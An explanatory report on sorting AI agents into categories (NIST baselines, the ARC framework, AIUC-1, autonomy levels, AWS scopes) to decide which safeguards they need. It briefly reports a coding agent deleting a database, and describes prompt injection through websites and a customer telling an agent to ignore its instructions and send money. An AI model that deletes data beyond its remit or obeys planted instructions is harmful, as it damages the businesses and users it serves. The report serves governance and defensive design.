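# Classifying AI agents by capability to decide which safety requirements apply, and what happens when the category is wrong

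## How a category decides which safety requirements apply

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, mostly through software tools such as databases, web browsers and payment systems. Companies, standards bodies and governments usually sort agents into categories and attach a list of safety requirements to each category, rather than writing separate rules for each agent. Some schemes sort by what an agent can do or how independently it acts, others by how dangerous its underlying model is or what job it does. The category determines which safeguards the builder must put in place and which ones a reviewer will look for.

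*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes a typical run of a customer-service agent, in which the agent retrieves a support ticket, looks up the customer's account, drafts a reply, checks the draft against a policy and sends it. Suppose a retailer classes such an agent as one that only handles information. The safety requirements for that category cover accurate answers and the protection of customer data. Some months later, the retailer connects a tool that lets the agent issue refunds.

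OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* includes an agent of this kind, with one tool for tracking orders and another for starting refunds. It also gives an example of an obvious attack, in which a customer tells the agent to ignore its instructions and send $1,000. OpenAI advises developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk based on whether it can change data or only read it, whether anyone can undo its actions, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. Large refunds should go to a person until developers are confident that the agent is reliable.

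If the retailer now moves the assistant to a category for agents that handle money, a reviewer will ask for a refund limit, a record of every payment, and a test in which someone tries to talk the agent into a refund it should refuse. If the assistant stays where it was, the reviewer works through the old list, finds every item in place, and approves the assistant even though nobody has looked at refunds.

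### From a description to a list of controls

Organisations choose and check an agent's safeguards in six steps, though they name and group the steps differently. They draw a boundary around the system, describe what is inside, assign a category, look up the requirements for that category, put controls in place to meet them, and verify that the controls work. A requirement states a result, for instance that the agent pays refunds only within its authority. A control is a safeguard that achieves that result, such as a refund limit enforced by the payment software.

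Drawing the boundary around an agent is part of what practitioners call scoping. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, lists many things that may belong inside the boundary, including the model and its instructions, memory, tools, credentials, sub-agents, human approval points, spending limits, monitoring and outside suppliers. If a retailer includes the chat window but leaves out the payment service, it will describe the agent as one that only talks, when the agent can also use the payment service.

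The description of an agent often comes from a form. The World Economic Forum (2025) proposes an "agent card", a sort of résumé that an organisation completes before it adopts an agent. The card covers seven dimensions, including the agent's function, predictability and autonomy. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that for two years ExxonMobil has put AI projects through an intake process with risk questionnaires, trained advisers and a tracking dashboard. The company found that the process worked well for conventional machine learning and generative AI applications but needed updating for agents.

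For the last two steps, AIUC works through a hypothetical case close to the retailer's. The risk is that an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The controls are meant to restrict it to approved tools, within the limits set for its identity and task. Evidence of the controls includes the tool settings, transaction limits and log of tool calls. An independent tester then tries to make the agent act outside its scope, and a report records the findings, the repairs and the remaining risk. The institution using the agent decides whether that risk is acceptable. AIUC publishes a private standard for agents, AIUC-1, and discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance, but accepting this sequence does not require a purchase.

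During verification, the tester checks the agent against a list of requirements that came from its category, so a mistake in the first three steps carries through the last three unless someone re-examines the category itself. For important deployments, AIUC recommends that a team separate from the developers challenge the risk classification as well as the controls.

Relying on categories is fragile, but the alternative is to study every agent from scratch. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes this as possible in the interim but "unsustainable in the long run". The paper addresses governance in Singapore's public sector, where one central team may have to oversee many projects. The number of agents is also growing. *AI Agents in Action* (World Economic Forum, 2026) notes that employees can now build agents for their own workflows on low-code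 platforms, and that some of these agents spread informally from team to team. With categories, low-risk agents can go through with little paperwork, developers can find out which safeguards a design will need before they build it, and reviewers are more likely to treat similar agents alike.

Assigning requirements by category loses detail. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* points out that a step's implications for governance depend on the steps before it. Sending an email is harmless after the agent has read a public help page, but may be a data breach after it has opened someone's account. A category assigned in advance can record that the agent reads accounts and sends email, but not the order in which it will do so, because the model determines that order while it runs.

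### What "capability" can mean

People who say that requirements should depend on an agent's capability may have quite different properties in mind.

*Action capability* is a kind of action that a deployed agent can carry out with its tools and permissions. Khoo and colleagues use "capability" in this sense in their Agentic Risk & Capability (ARC) framework, which lists business transactions as one such capability; a refund tool fits that entry. *Model capability* is how well the underlying model performs a kind of task, whatever tools a deployment gives it. A model that is very good at finding software flaws still has that skill when a retailer uses it to answer questions about parcels. *Autonomy* is how far the agent acts without a person's approval. An assistant that issues refunds immediately is more autonomous than one that proposes them for a clerk to confirm, even if both have the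 same model and payment tool.

Publications use these terms inconsistently. Zheng and colleagues grade an agent's "inherent technical capability" by its perception, reasoning, planning and use of tools, which combines the model's skill with the equipment around it. Their central distinction is still useful: capability limits how much independence an agent could handle, while the organisation decides separately how much to allow, much as a competent employee may still need approval before spending money. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) deliberately combines the properties in its guidance for organisations that deploy agents, tying the risk of an agent's actions to their scope, their reversibility and the agent's level of autonomy. The guidance dates from January 2026, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports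 a revision on 20 May.

Agents can also be classified by purpose, meaning the job they do, or by impact, meaning how much harm would follow if they failed. Either classification can differ from one based on capability. Khoo and colleagues observe that an invented statement might be tolerable in marketing copy but unacceptable in legal work, though the same agent with the same tools could write both. Agents that do the same job can also differ in capability. In Zheng and colleagues' scheme, a market forecaster that runs only a statistical time-series model belongs at the lowest capability level, while a forecasting agent that reasons its way to advice belongs one level up.

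The differences become practical when something about the agent changes. The table applies three changes to the retailer's assistant, one at a time.

| Property | Retailer adds the refund tool, with staff approving each refund | Retailer swaps in a stronger model | Retailer drops staff approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action capability | Rises | Same | Same |
| Model capability | Same | Rises | Same |
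| Autonomy | Same | Same | Rises |
| Purpose | Same: customer service | Same | Same |
| Possible impact | Rises: money can leave the company | Roughly the same | Same loss per refund, but no clerk to catch errors |

A company that classifies agents only by purpose would have no reason to reclassify the assistant in any of these cases. A company that classifies them only by model capability would respond to the new model but overlook the payments and the missing clerk.

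### Model, agent and deployment

A category also has to apply to either a model, an agent or a deployment. The model is the trained network, which may be used in thousands of products. The agent is that model together with its instructions, tools and memory. The deployment is the agent at work in a particular organisation, with real permissions and data, human approvals and connections to other systems. AIUC proposes similar definitions, in which an agent is a component that selects and executes actions, and an agentic system is everything through which one or more agents operate, including people.

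A good safety result for a model does not show that an agent built on it is safe. Khoo and colleagues cite several studies in which agents were more prone to unsafe behaviour than their underlying models. An assessor who examines only the model has also not seen the deployment's refund limit, credentials or approval step, so AIUC concludes that such an assessment cannot establish whether the configured system is under proper control. This conclusion suits AIUC, whose standard covers whole systems, but it is hard to dispute because those details are not part of the model.

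Moving from agent to deployment brings the same difficulty. According to the World Economic Forum, one agent can carry very different risks depending on which organisational or technical boundaries it crosses. An assistant used inside one company can rely on that company's identity checks and access controls. If the same assistant runs on a platform shared by several firms, there may be no single authority to run those checks.

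Deciding which unit to classify is even harder when a system has several agents. In one of OpenAI's examples, a "triage" agent passes every customer message to a specialist, and only the order-management specialist has the refund tool. Classified on its own, the triage agent would be listed as unable to issue refunds, but a customer who deceives it may reach the agent that can. Zheng and colleagues warn that autonomous behaviour may emerge from the interaction of components, and the World Economic Forum accordingly treats collaborating agents as one system when deciding what they may do.

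A good record in one deployment also doesn't show that the model will be safe in another. If the retailer's assistant has run for a year without trouble, the reason may be a low refund limit or an attentive clerk, and a second company that uses the same model without either can't rely on that record. Defects in the model, however, do carry over between deployments. The World Economic Forum notes that many of an organisation's agents may share one model, so a single weakness can spread through all of them at once. Evidence about the model is therefore useful for every deployment, though it isn't enough to show that any of them is safe.

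### Under-classification, over-classification and the control gap

Under-classification means placing a system in a category with fewer requirements than its true properties call for, as with the refund-paying assistant still on the information-only list. Over-classification means placing it in a category with more requirements than they call for, as when the retailer puts the original, talk-only assistant through payment-fraud testing. A scheme that sorts on several properties can make both errors with one agent, for example by grading its autonomy too strictly and having no entry for payments.

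Under-classification causes harm through the *control gap*, the set of controls that the right category would have required and the assigned category did not. For the assistant, these are the refund limit, the payment log and the adversarial test. A tester has a chance of discovering that a required refund limit does not work, but if the limit was never required, no one has been told to test it. The retailer may have set a limit anyway out of prudence, but no reviewer will confirm it and an engineer may later remove it.

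Over-classification causes harm more slowly. Unneeded controls take time and can make a harmless tool too cumbersome to use. They also make the classification scheme less effective. Zheng and colleagues expect people to apply an overly complex framework inconsistently or ignore it, and a team that has learned to avoid the classification form will avoid it for risky agents too.

### The US federal scheme

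The US government sorted computer systems this way long before AI agents existed. Congress directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to produce a method for categorising federal information systems, guidelines on what belongs in each category, and minimum security requirements for each (NIST, 2004). *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (Ross and Swanson), known as FIPS 199, set out the method. For each system, an agency separately rates the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity (protection against improper changes) and availability as low, moderate or high. NIST defines a low rating for confidentiality as meaning that disclosure could be expected to have "a limited adverse effect".

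NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), numbered SP 800-53B, turns the ratings into safeguards. The highest of the three becomes the impact level of the whole system:

impact level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

That level selects one of three baselines, which are ready-made sets of controls from the larger SP 800-53 catalogue. NIST justifies the rule on the grounds that a compromise of one of the three objectives usually affects the others eventually. The rule tends to over-classify, and agencies correct for this by tailoring the baseline, which means removing, adding or adjusting controls. They must account for every control in the baseline and record their reasons for any they drop. The baselines do not take into account insider threats or persistent, well-resourced attackers, so an agency that faces either will probably need to add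 controls to its baseline.

Under this scheme, a new capability can leave an agent's baseline unchanged, because the category depends only on the highest of its three ratings. Suppose the retailer's assistant already rates moderate for confidentiality, because it reads customer accounts, and low on the other two counts. Adding the refund tool might raise integrity from low to moderate, but the highest rating would still be moderate, so the baseline would not change. Any control specific to payments would have to come from tailoring, which depends on someone noticing that the assistant can now issue refunds.

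## Tagging agents by the actions they can take

NIST's ratings measure how much harm a failure would cause, so the retailer may be able to add a refund tool without changing its assistant's baseline. Two newer schemes base requirements on the actions an agent can take. In both, an assessor gives the agent one or more *capability tags*, which are labels for things it can do, such as run code or make payments, and then looks up the requirements for each tag. Khoo and colleagues published one of them, the ARC framework, in December 2025 for organisations that want to govern their own agents. Two of its three authors work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. The other, AIUC-1, is a private standard that outside auditors use to certify agents, mainly ones that companies sell to other companies.

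### ARC's thirteen capabilities

Khoo and colleagues define a capability as an action that a system can carry out autonomously, and they list 13 capabilities in three groups. Cognitive capabilities cover how the system plans and divides its work, interaction capabilities cover its dealings with people and outside systems, and operational capabilities cover what it does to code, data and infrastructure. The last column of the table shows how many entries each capability has in the paper's draft risk register, a list of things that can go wrong.

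| Group | Capability | What the system can do | Risks in the draft register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Planning and goal management | Turn a broad instruction into detailed steps and revise them | 2 |
| Cognitive | Agent delegation | Assign subtasks to other agents and coordinate them | 2 |
| Cognitive | Tool use | Choose the best of several tools for a subtask | 1 |
| Interaction | Natural language communication | Converse with people and write documents | 0 |
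| Interaction | Multimodal understanding and generation | Take in or produce images, audio or video | 6 |
| Interaction | Official communication | Publish messages on the organisation's behalf without human oversight | 2 |
| Interaction | Business transactions | Exchange money, services or commitments with outsiders | 2 |
| Interaction | Internet and search access | Search the web for information | 2 |
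| Interaction | Computer use | Operate a screen with mouse and keyboard | 2 |
| Interaction | Other programmatic interfaces | Exchange data with outside software or send it commands | 1 |
| Operational | Code execution | Write, run and debug code | 2 |
| Operational | File and data management | Read, create and change files and databases | 4 |
| Operational | System management | Change settings, computing resources and access controls | 2 |

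Khoo and colleagues object to attaching requirements to individual tools, though this might seem more precise because a tool is a specific piece of software. They point out that many tools do the same thing, such as the four competing services they name that let an agent search the web. A single tool can also do many things. The connector for GitHub, a site for storing code, lets agents read other people's proposed changes and also commit code themselves. New tools appear so quickly that a list of controls for each would soon be obsolete, inconsistent and too restrictive. Khoo and colleagues also think that people without technical training, who often have to judge how serious a failure would be, find it easier to reason about the dangers of an action than about those of a product.

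The drawback of this choice is that a tag can hide important differences. An agent that can only read a database and an agent that can delete it both have the file and data management capability. GitHub's connector might fall under "other programmatic interfaces" whether the agent uses it to read code or to change it. OpenAI advises rating each tool by whether it can change data, which separates these cases immediately. Under ARC, the team separates them later, when it scores each risk.

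The word "autonomously" in the definition also causes problems. Official communication covers only messages sent without human oversight, so an agent lacks that capability if an editor must approve every announcement it makes. Payments are harder to classify, because one control Khoo and colleagues recommend is to let the agent only propose a transaction and have separate software execute it. An agent built this way arguably no longer executes transactions, but if its owner removes the tag for that reason, the requirement for the separate software disappears too. It is safer to tag every action the agent can initiate and treat approval steps as controls.

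Systems with several agents are simpler to tag. According to GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers*, a step-by-step guide to the framework, a system has a capability if any of its agents has it. OpenAI's triage agent cannot issue refunds, but it can pass a customer to an agent that does, so the system containing both would get the business transactions tag.

### From tags to controls

Some risks exist whatever actions an agent can take, and Khoo and colleagues put these in a baseline that applies to every system. They derive part of the baseline from an agent's components (its model, tools, instructions and memory) and the rest from the system's design, meaning how its agents connect, their roles and access rights, and the monitoring around them. The draft register has 18 baseline risks, including false information that an attacker plants in the agent's memory, permissions broader than the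 job needs, and records without enough detail to reconstruct a failure. Another 28 risks are tied to particular capabilities, for a total of 46.

A risk belongs in the register only if it has an origin in one of these elements, a way of failing and a harmful result. Khoo and colleagues distinguish three ways of failing: the agent performs badly, an attacker manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. The harmful results range from data breaches to discriminatory content. One entry concerns *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. When the text is on a website, the risk originates in internet access, arises through manipulation and can lead to any of the listed harms. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that research or real cases support, because it's easy to invent combinations that make no sense.

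The team then scores each applicable risk from 1 to 5 for impact and from 1 to 5 for likelihood. Impact depends heavily on the setting, including how sensitive the data are and whether the system supports critical infrastructure. Likelihood depends more on how easily an attack or failure could occur. The organisation sets a minimum for each score, and in the worked examples a risk counts as relevant if it reaches both:

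impact ≥ impact threshold, and likelihood ≥ likelihood threshold

Only relevant risks need explicit controls. The draft register contains 88 controls at three levels. Teams must adopt cardinal controls (Level 0) exactly as written; one requires running an agent's code only in an isolated environment with network access off by default. They should adopt or meaningfully adapt standard controls (Level 1), such as requiring human approval before high-impact actions. For high-risk systems, Khoo and colleagues recommend best-practice controls (Level 2), such as running fraud detection on every transaction an agent proposes. After putting the controls in place, the team judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and adds more controls if it is not.

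The retailer's assistant gets the business transactions tag because it has a refund tool, and with the tag come two risks. The agent might make payments beyond its authority or leak the credentials it uses to pay. The retailer scores both risks and, if the scores exceed its thresholds, looks up the controls.

The form of the threshold affects which risks are kept. In GovTech's guide, teams appear to multiply the impact and likelihood scores and keep risks above 9, the product of 3 and 3. A rare but disastrous failure with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2 scores 10, so it is kept. With separate thresholds that require at least 3 on each score, it would be dropped because its likelihood is too low. A risk that scores 3 on both would meet the separate thresholds, but its product does not exceed 9. An organisation worried about rare disasters therefore has a reason to prefer multiplication,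 or to make an exception for the highest impact scores.

Risk scoring can also leave existing safeguards off the list of required controls. The paper's appendix gives a hypothetical research agent a likelihood of 1 for the risk of using an untrustworthy model, because the agent already uses models from trusted providers. The risk therefore falls below the threshold, and no controls are required for it. One of the cardinal controls for that risk is to use only models from trusted developers. Because this control isn't required, a developer could later switch to an unvetted model without violating anything on the list. Teams could avoid this by scoring each risk as if the safeguard were absent.

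Capabilities can also be more dangerous in combination. For example, an agent that can browse the web and run code may follow hidden instructions on a web page and run malicious code. Looking up each tag separately gives the team one list of risks for internet access and another for code execution, but no entry for the combination. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge such combined risks but leave them to the final review of the risks that remain after controls are in place, and the team has no list of combined risks to use in that review.

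### The Researcher and the Vibe Coder

Khoo and colleagues apply the framework to two hypothetical agents. One, the Researcher, takes a question from a user, clarifies its scope, plans the work, searches the web and writes a report. Its capabilities are planning, natural language communication and internet access. It does not have the tool use capability, because search is its only tool and it has no others to choose from. Prompt injection through malicious websites scores 4 for impact because a manipulated agent could cause harm well beyond the system itself. It scores 5 for likelihood because attackers have done it in real cases and need no access to the system.

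The Vibe Coder lets people without technical skills build simple web applications by describing what they want. It writes the code, runs it, shows the user a preview and places the finished application in a staging environment, where people can test it before real use. In addition to the Researcher's three capabilities, it has tool use, code execution, file and data management, and system management. The risk that it deletes or overwrites a database scores 3 for impact, because the application is still in staging, and 4 for likelihood, because other coding agents, such as Replit's, have done this.

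| | Researcher | Vibe Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 3 | 7 |
| Applicable risks | 38 | 48 |
| Threshold for impact | 3 | 3 |
| Threshold for likelihood | 4 | 3 |
| Relevant risks | 10 | 25 |
| Controls for those risks | 17 | No figure given |

Most of the applicable risks come from the baseline. Khoo and colleagues say the Vibe Coder has twice as many capability risks as the Researcher. If the two agents share one baseline, it must contain 28 risks, which leaves 10 capability risks for the Researcher and 20 for the Vibe Coder. The scoring separates the agents much further than the tags do, since about a quarter of the Researcher's risks are scored as relevant, compared with about half of the Vibe Coder's.

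Part of that difference may come from the company rather than the agent. The Vibe Coder's owner is more cautious and sets a lower likelihood threshold, so more risks count as relevant. Khoo and colleagues cite this as one reason for the longer list, but because the tags and the threshold change together, the totals don't show how much each contributes. The appendix scores the Researcher's risks one by one, which allows a partial check. Applying the Vibe Coder's lower threshold to those scores adds no relevant risks, because no risk with an impact of 3 or more has a likelihood of exactly 3.

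But that appendix does not reproduce the example's totals. It has 28 rows, one of them a duplicate, and marks nine risks as relevant, only three of which are among the ten listed in the main text. Two of the main text's ten are numbered 53 and 54, although the printed register ends at 46. The Vibe Coder also has 48 applicable risks, more than the whole register contains. The examples probably use an earlier, longer version. They still illustrate the method, but readers cannot check the totals of 38, 10 and 17 against the printed register.

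The printed register lists no risks under natural language communication. It puts six risks of generated content, including invented facts, unqualified medical or legal advice and offensive content, under multimodal understanding and generation, a capability the Researcher does not have. The appendix still scores the Researcher on all six and marks four as relevant. A developer who looked up only the Researcher's three tags and the baseline in the register would have found five of the nine relevant risks and missed invented facts, perhaps the most obvious danger in a research assistant.

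Some controls also appear to be in the wrong rows of the table. A control that requires the user's confirmation before any business transaction is in the row for inaccurate promises in official communications. If the retailer tagged its assistant for business transactions alone and followed the table literally, it would not find this control. Such errors are easy to correct, and Khoo and colleagues call the register preliminary and expect organisations to keep updating it. But when hundreds of teams rely on one table, a single misplaced control can end up missing from many agents.

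The version Khoo and colleagues published in the proceedings of a 2026 conference repeats the figures for both agents and moves the register to a website. They leave validating the risks and controls to future work. So neither example shows that the recommended controls reduce the harm an agent causes, or that two teams would give the same risk the same score.

### A fact-checking system at GovTech

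The guide from GovTech Singapore applies the framework to the Agentic Fact Checker, a system built by the agency's own staff. The system uses six agents to break a text into claims, decide which claims need checking, search the web and an internal knowledge base, and weigh the evidence. The team uses an older version of the capability list and assigns it six capabilities. Together with the baseline, these produce 35 risks, six of which pass the threshold. Three of the six concern prompt injection, through poor handling of inputs, malicious websites or malicious files. A fourth concerns a model that is vulnerable to prompt injection.

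The other two are invented facts and unreliable sources. The guide lists 13 controls for the six risks, including filters that look for hidden instructions and a display that lets users compare each answer with its source.

Scoring can account for limits on a capability that the tags do not show. The Fact Checker has the file and data management capability, and one risk of that capability is data deletion. The team gives this risk the lowest possible scores because the system can only read its databases, so the team does not have to build protections against deletion.

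The example also shows how much depends on individual judgement. The team considers whether an early mistake could spread from one agent to the next, scores the risk 3 for impact and 2 for likelihood, and drops it. When the team later reviews the remaining risks, it names a closely related one, invented information that passes through several verification steps, as one of three key concerns and calls it particularly likely for new or complex claims. The appendix on the Researcher scores the same general risk 4 for both impact and likelihood. Those scores may differ because the systems do, but the Fact Checker's team seems to have changed its mind about its own system between two steps of one assessment. It caught the problem because the framework includes a final review.

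### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 has the same basic structure of tags and requirements, but its publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), decides most of the content in advance. Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* counts 51 requirements and 130 controls, with half of the controls mandatory and half optional. The account is well informed but not neutral, because Limebear writes for ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate and helps AIUC with the voice requirements.

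The requirements fall into six areas. Data and privacy covers what data an agent can reach and how to prevent leaks, including leaks between customers. Security covers prompt injection and other attacks, user access and unauthorised actions. Safety covers harmful outputs, such as biased or deceptive ones, and testing before release. Reliability has only four requirements, which are safeguards against invented facts and unsafe tool calls, and outside tests of each. Accountability includes plans for AI failures, checks on suppliers, activity logs and a duty to tell users they are dealing with an AI. Society has two requirements, on cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse.

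An agent's capabilities partly determine which of these requirements it must meet. Limebear names four capabilities that have requirements of their own: text generation, voice generation, code generation and automation. For example, the myctrl.tools copy of requirement D004, *Third-party testing of tool calls*, has three labels: its application is mandatory, its frequency is every three months and its capability is automation. This testing is therefore mandatory for agents with the automation tag and no others.

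The retailer's original assistant, which only answers questions, would have the text generation tag. Once it can issue refunds, the automation tag also applies, and so does D004, which requires independent experts to test whether the assistant takes unauthorised actions, reaches restricted information or makes decisions outside its intended scope. The retailer also needs a report of the tests and records of the testers' qualifications and independence. These tests are similar to the adversarial refund test that the assistant was not given while it stayed on the information-only list.

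AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so the number of requirements can change. The update for the first quarter of 2026 added a scoping questionnaire about an agent's capabilities, according to *AIUC-1*, an unofficial wiki at ai-era.pages.dev. In March, the compliance vendor Aguardic counted 49 requirements, including seven on data and privacy, all mandatory, and nine on security, some of them optional. The July release added two for agents that generate code. A008 covers secrets such as passwords and access keys, and B010 covers the security of the generated code. Lovable (2026) gave the total as 51 on 22 July, when it announced that it had become the first coding agent platform to earn the certificate, and Limebear also counts 51.

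The argument for treating code separately from text is that people use it differently. Lovable's *Setting the standard for agentic development* (2026), written jointly with AIUC, explains that a person reads a chatbot's answer, while a coding agent produces software, database structures and settings that act directly on live systems. A sceptical reader may catch a mistake in an answer. But a password left in a program may become public as soon as the program goes online, and the people who use platforms like Lovable often lack the training to notice it.

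According to Schellman, an audit firm, a company seeking certification first defines which systems the assessment will cover, and a company with several agents typically starts with its riskiest. A certificate therefore covers only the agents that the company put forward, and its other agents may not have been assessed at all. The company next fixes the gaps found in the initial review. AIUC then tests the working system with simulated misuse, and an auditor examines the evidence and decides whether to issue the certificate. ElevenLabs's agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* also describes a more conventional part of the assessment, an audit of the company's governance, policies and processes.

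Tags are harder to apply when one company builds an agent on another's certified platform. According to Limebear, customers of ElevenLabs's platform start with up to 75 per cent of the requirements already met, and the Italian property site Immobiliare.it certified its voice agent in four weeks. Sharing the work makes sense for safeguards built into the platform, but the actions an agent can take depend largely on the tools each customer connects. If one customer's agent answers questions about flats and another's takes deposits for them, the platform's evidence is not enough to show whether the second agent handles money safely.

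AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests and accredits the auditors. The Next Web's *Lovable’s answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd’s* reports that it also underwrites the risk. These combined roles give buyers reason to ask how independent the result is. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* also treats the certificate's value as an open question that depends on its structure, governance and market acceptance.

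### Granularity, relevance and missing tags

ARC divides actions more finely than AIUC-1. Agents that pay refunds, edit a database or book meeting rooms have different ARC tags and different risks, but AIUC-1 would probably class all three as automation. AIUC-1 divides outputs more finely, with separate requirements for voice. ARC groups speech with images and video, and the six risks in that category concern the content of any of these outputs, such as offensive or invented statements. A company that sells a telephone agent would therefore learn more about the dangers of synthetic speech from AIUC-1, but more about the dangers of payments from ARC.

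The schemes also differ in who decides which risks are relevant. Under ARC, developers declare their system's capabilities, relevant risks and controls on a form, and a central team in the same organisation validates and audits the answers. The organisation chooses its own thresholds, and the guide recommends that teams either adopt a control or explain why they haven't. This flexibility spared the Fact Checker's developers some pointless work. It also gives a team with a deadline several ways to shorten its list of controls, since lowering one score by one point can remove a risk and all its controls.

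AIUC makes most of these decisions once, for everybody. An agent with the automation tag needs outside testing of its tool calls even if its developers consider a failure unlikely. Buyers can therefore compare two certified agents more easily than two agents assessed under ARC by organisations with different thresholds. The drawback is over-classification. An agent that only books meeting rooms would need the same quarterly tests as one that moves money, although the testers can presumably finish sooner. Companies keep some discretion, because half of the controls are optional and they choose which agents to submit.

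Neither list of tags covers everything an agent might do. Suppose a property company lets an agent unlock doors for delivery drivers. None of ARC's 13 capabilities mentions physical devices. The 18 baseline risks would still apply, and the developers would probably file the lock under "other programmatic interfaces", because the agent sends it commands through software. That tag adds only the risk that the agent might use an unfamiliar interface incorrectly, not the risk that a burglar might persuade it to open the door. GovTech's guide partly addresses this by advising teams to imagine the worst that could happen if a capability malfunctioned or someone misused it. Developers who do this for a door lock will quickly think of the burglar, whom they would miss if they only worked through the register.

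AIUC-1 would probably handle the door better. Unlocking it is an action, so the automation tag applies, and D004 covers unauthorised actions in general. A tester would have to try to get the door open without permission, even though no requirement mentions locks. The broad tag is less useful for a new kind of output. An agent that designs machine parts doesn't produce ordinary text, voice or code, so it would presumably face only the general and automation requirements until AIUC wrote others. Coding agents faced a similar delay, since the requirements on secrets and secure code arrived only in July 2026. An organisation that uses ARC can add a missing risk to its own register the day someone notices it, but this protects only its own agents. A new AIUC-1 requirement has to wait for a quarterly release, but it then applies to every agent with the relevant tag that seeks certification.

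## Grading agents by autonomy and authority

The same capability tag covers an agent that pays suppliers on its own and one that waits for a manager to approve each payment. Several schemes separate these cases by grading how independently an agent acts, and some also record how much authority it has. Suppose a company's purchasing assistant compares suppliers and orders office equipment. It may spend up to $500 on an order, and a manager must approve anything larger.

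### Five levels based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to work without its user's involvement. The user is the person or other agent that makes the original request. The essay describes five levels of autonomy, and the user has a different role at each.

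| Level | User's role | Who does the work | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads, and the agent helps on request | Directs the whole workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, often in parallel | Edits the agent's work or takes over a task |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences | Comments, pauses the agent or requests changes |
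| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Supplies passwords, approves or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision | Reads the logs and can use an emergency off switch |

Levels 3 and 4 can look alike because the agent leads at both and sometimes turns to the user. The essay distinguishes them with the example of an agent that writes a research report. At Level 3, the agent asks what the user wants from the report, while at Level 4 it has already chosen a format and only asks the user to confirm it.

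The essay describes this research agent at all five levels, changing only the user's role and keeping the model, tools and environment the same. At Level 1 the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research, and at Level 5 it delivers a finished report with data analysis. The essay therefore concludes, much as Zheng and colleagues do, that autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from capability. Even a weak agent can run unattended if its task is simple and well defined.

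Data on how people use agents partly support this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it stops. The 99.9th percentile of these durations rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise did not jump when new models came out, which suggests that greater capability was not the only cause.

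But users, as well as developers, help set an agent's autonomy level. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned off manual approval entirely in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. The same product could therefore have different autonomy levels for different users.

### Autonomy certificates

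The essay proposes that an outside body, such as a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, should issue *autonomy certificates*. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To get one, the developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent will behave at a particular level and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests. The developer would need to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment, although a minor change could go through a faster review.

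Such a certificate would be hard to rely on if users can change the agent's settings. A Level 4 certificate no longer describes an agent once its user turns off approvals. The issuer would have to test the most permissive setting, or the developer would have to lock the approvals in place.

The essay suggests testing agents with an "assisted evaluation". The tester chooses a success threshold and first lets the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If it reaches the threshold on all of them, it is at Level 5. Otherwise the tester repeats the tasks with a helper who approves or rejects actions, as a Level 4 user would, and increases the help in each further run until the agent succeeds. The kind of help it needed determines its level.

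This procedure could under-classify some dangerous agents, because it measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, which may differ from how much it seeks. For example, a purchasing assistant that orders the wrong goods without asking anyone would fail when working alone. The tester would then try lower levels and might settle on one, even though the assistant spends money unsupervised. To avoid this, the tester could also record every consequential action the agent takes without asking.

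### Four scopes for agency and autonomy

The second scheme, the *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, distinguishes agency from autonomy. Agency is the range of actions that people permit and enable a system to take, and autonomy is how independently it decides and acts. An unofficial wiki page, *AWS Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, quotes the definitions and dates the matrix to 21 November 2025.

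AWS illustrates its four scopes with an agent that schedules meetings, and each scope adds controls:

- **Scope 1, no agency.** A person asks for free times, and the agent searches calendars but cannot book anything. The controls check who is asking, validate the inputs and keep the agent to its read-only workflow.
- **Scope 2, prescribed agency.** The agent prepares invitations, and a person must approve them before they go out. This scope adds a reliable approval process and a secure channel between the agent and the approver.
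- **Scope 3, supervised agency.** A person asks for a meeting, and the agent books it without further approval. This scope adds continuous monitoring, checks on the agent's behaviour and an effective off switch.
- **Scope 4, full agency.** The agent reads some meeting notes, notices that the participants agreed to meet again and sends invitations unprompted. This scope adds advanced monitoring, detection of unusual behaviour and automatic containment.

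Six areas of security apply at every scope: identity, memory, logging, guardrails, limits on action, and the coordination of tools and other systems. The requirements in each area become stricter as the scope rises. For identity, ordinary logins and read-only accounts are enough at the lower scopes. Higher scopes require credentials issued only when the agent needs them, as well as repeated checks of who is acting. One purpose is to stop people from using an agent to do things they aren't permitted to do themselves.

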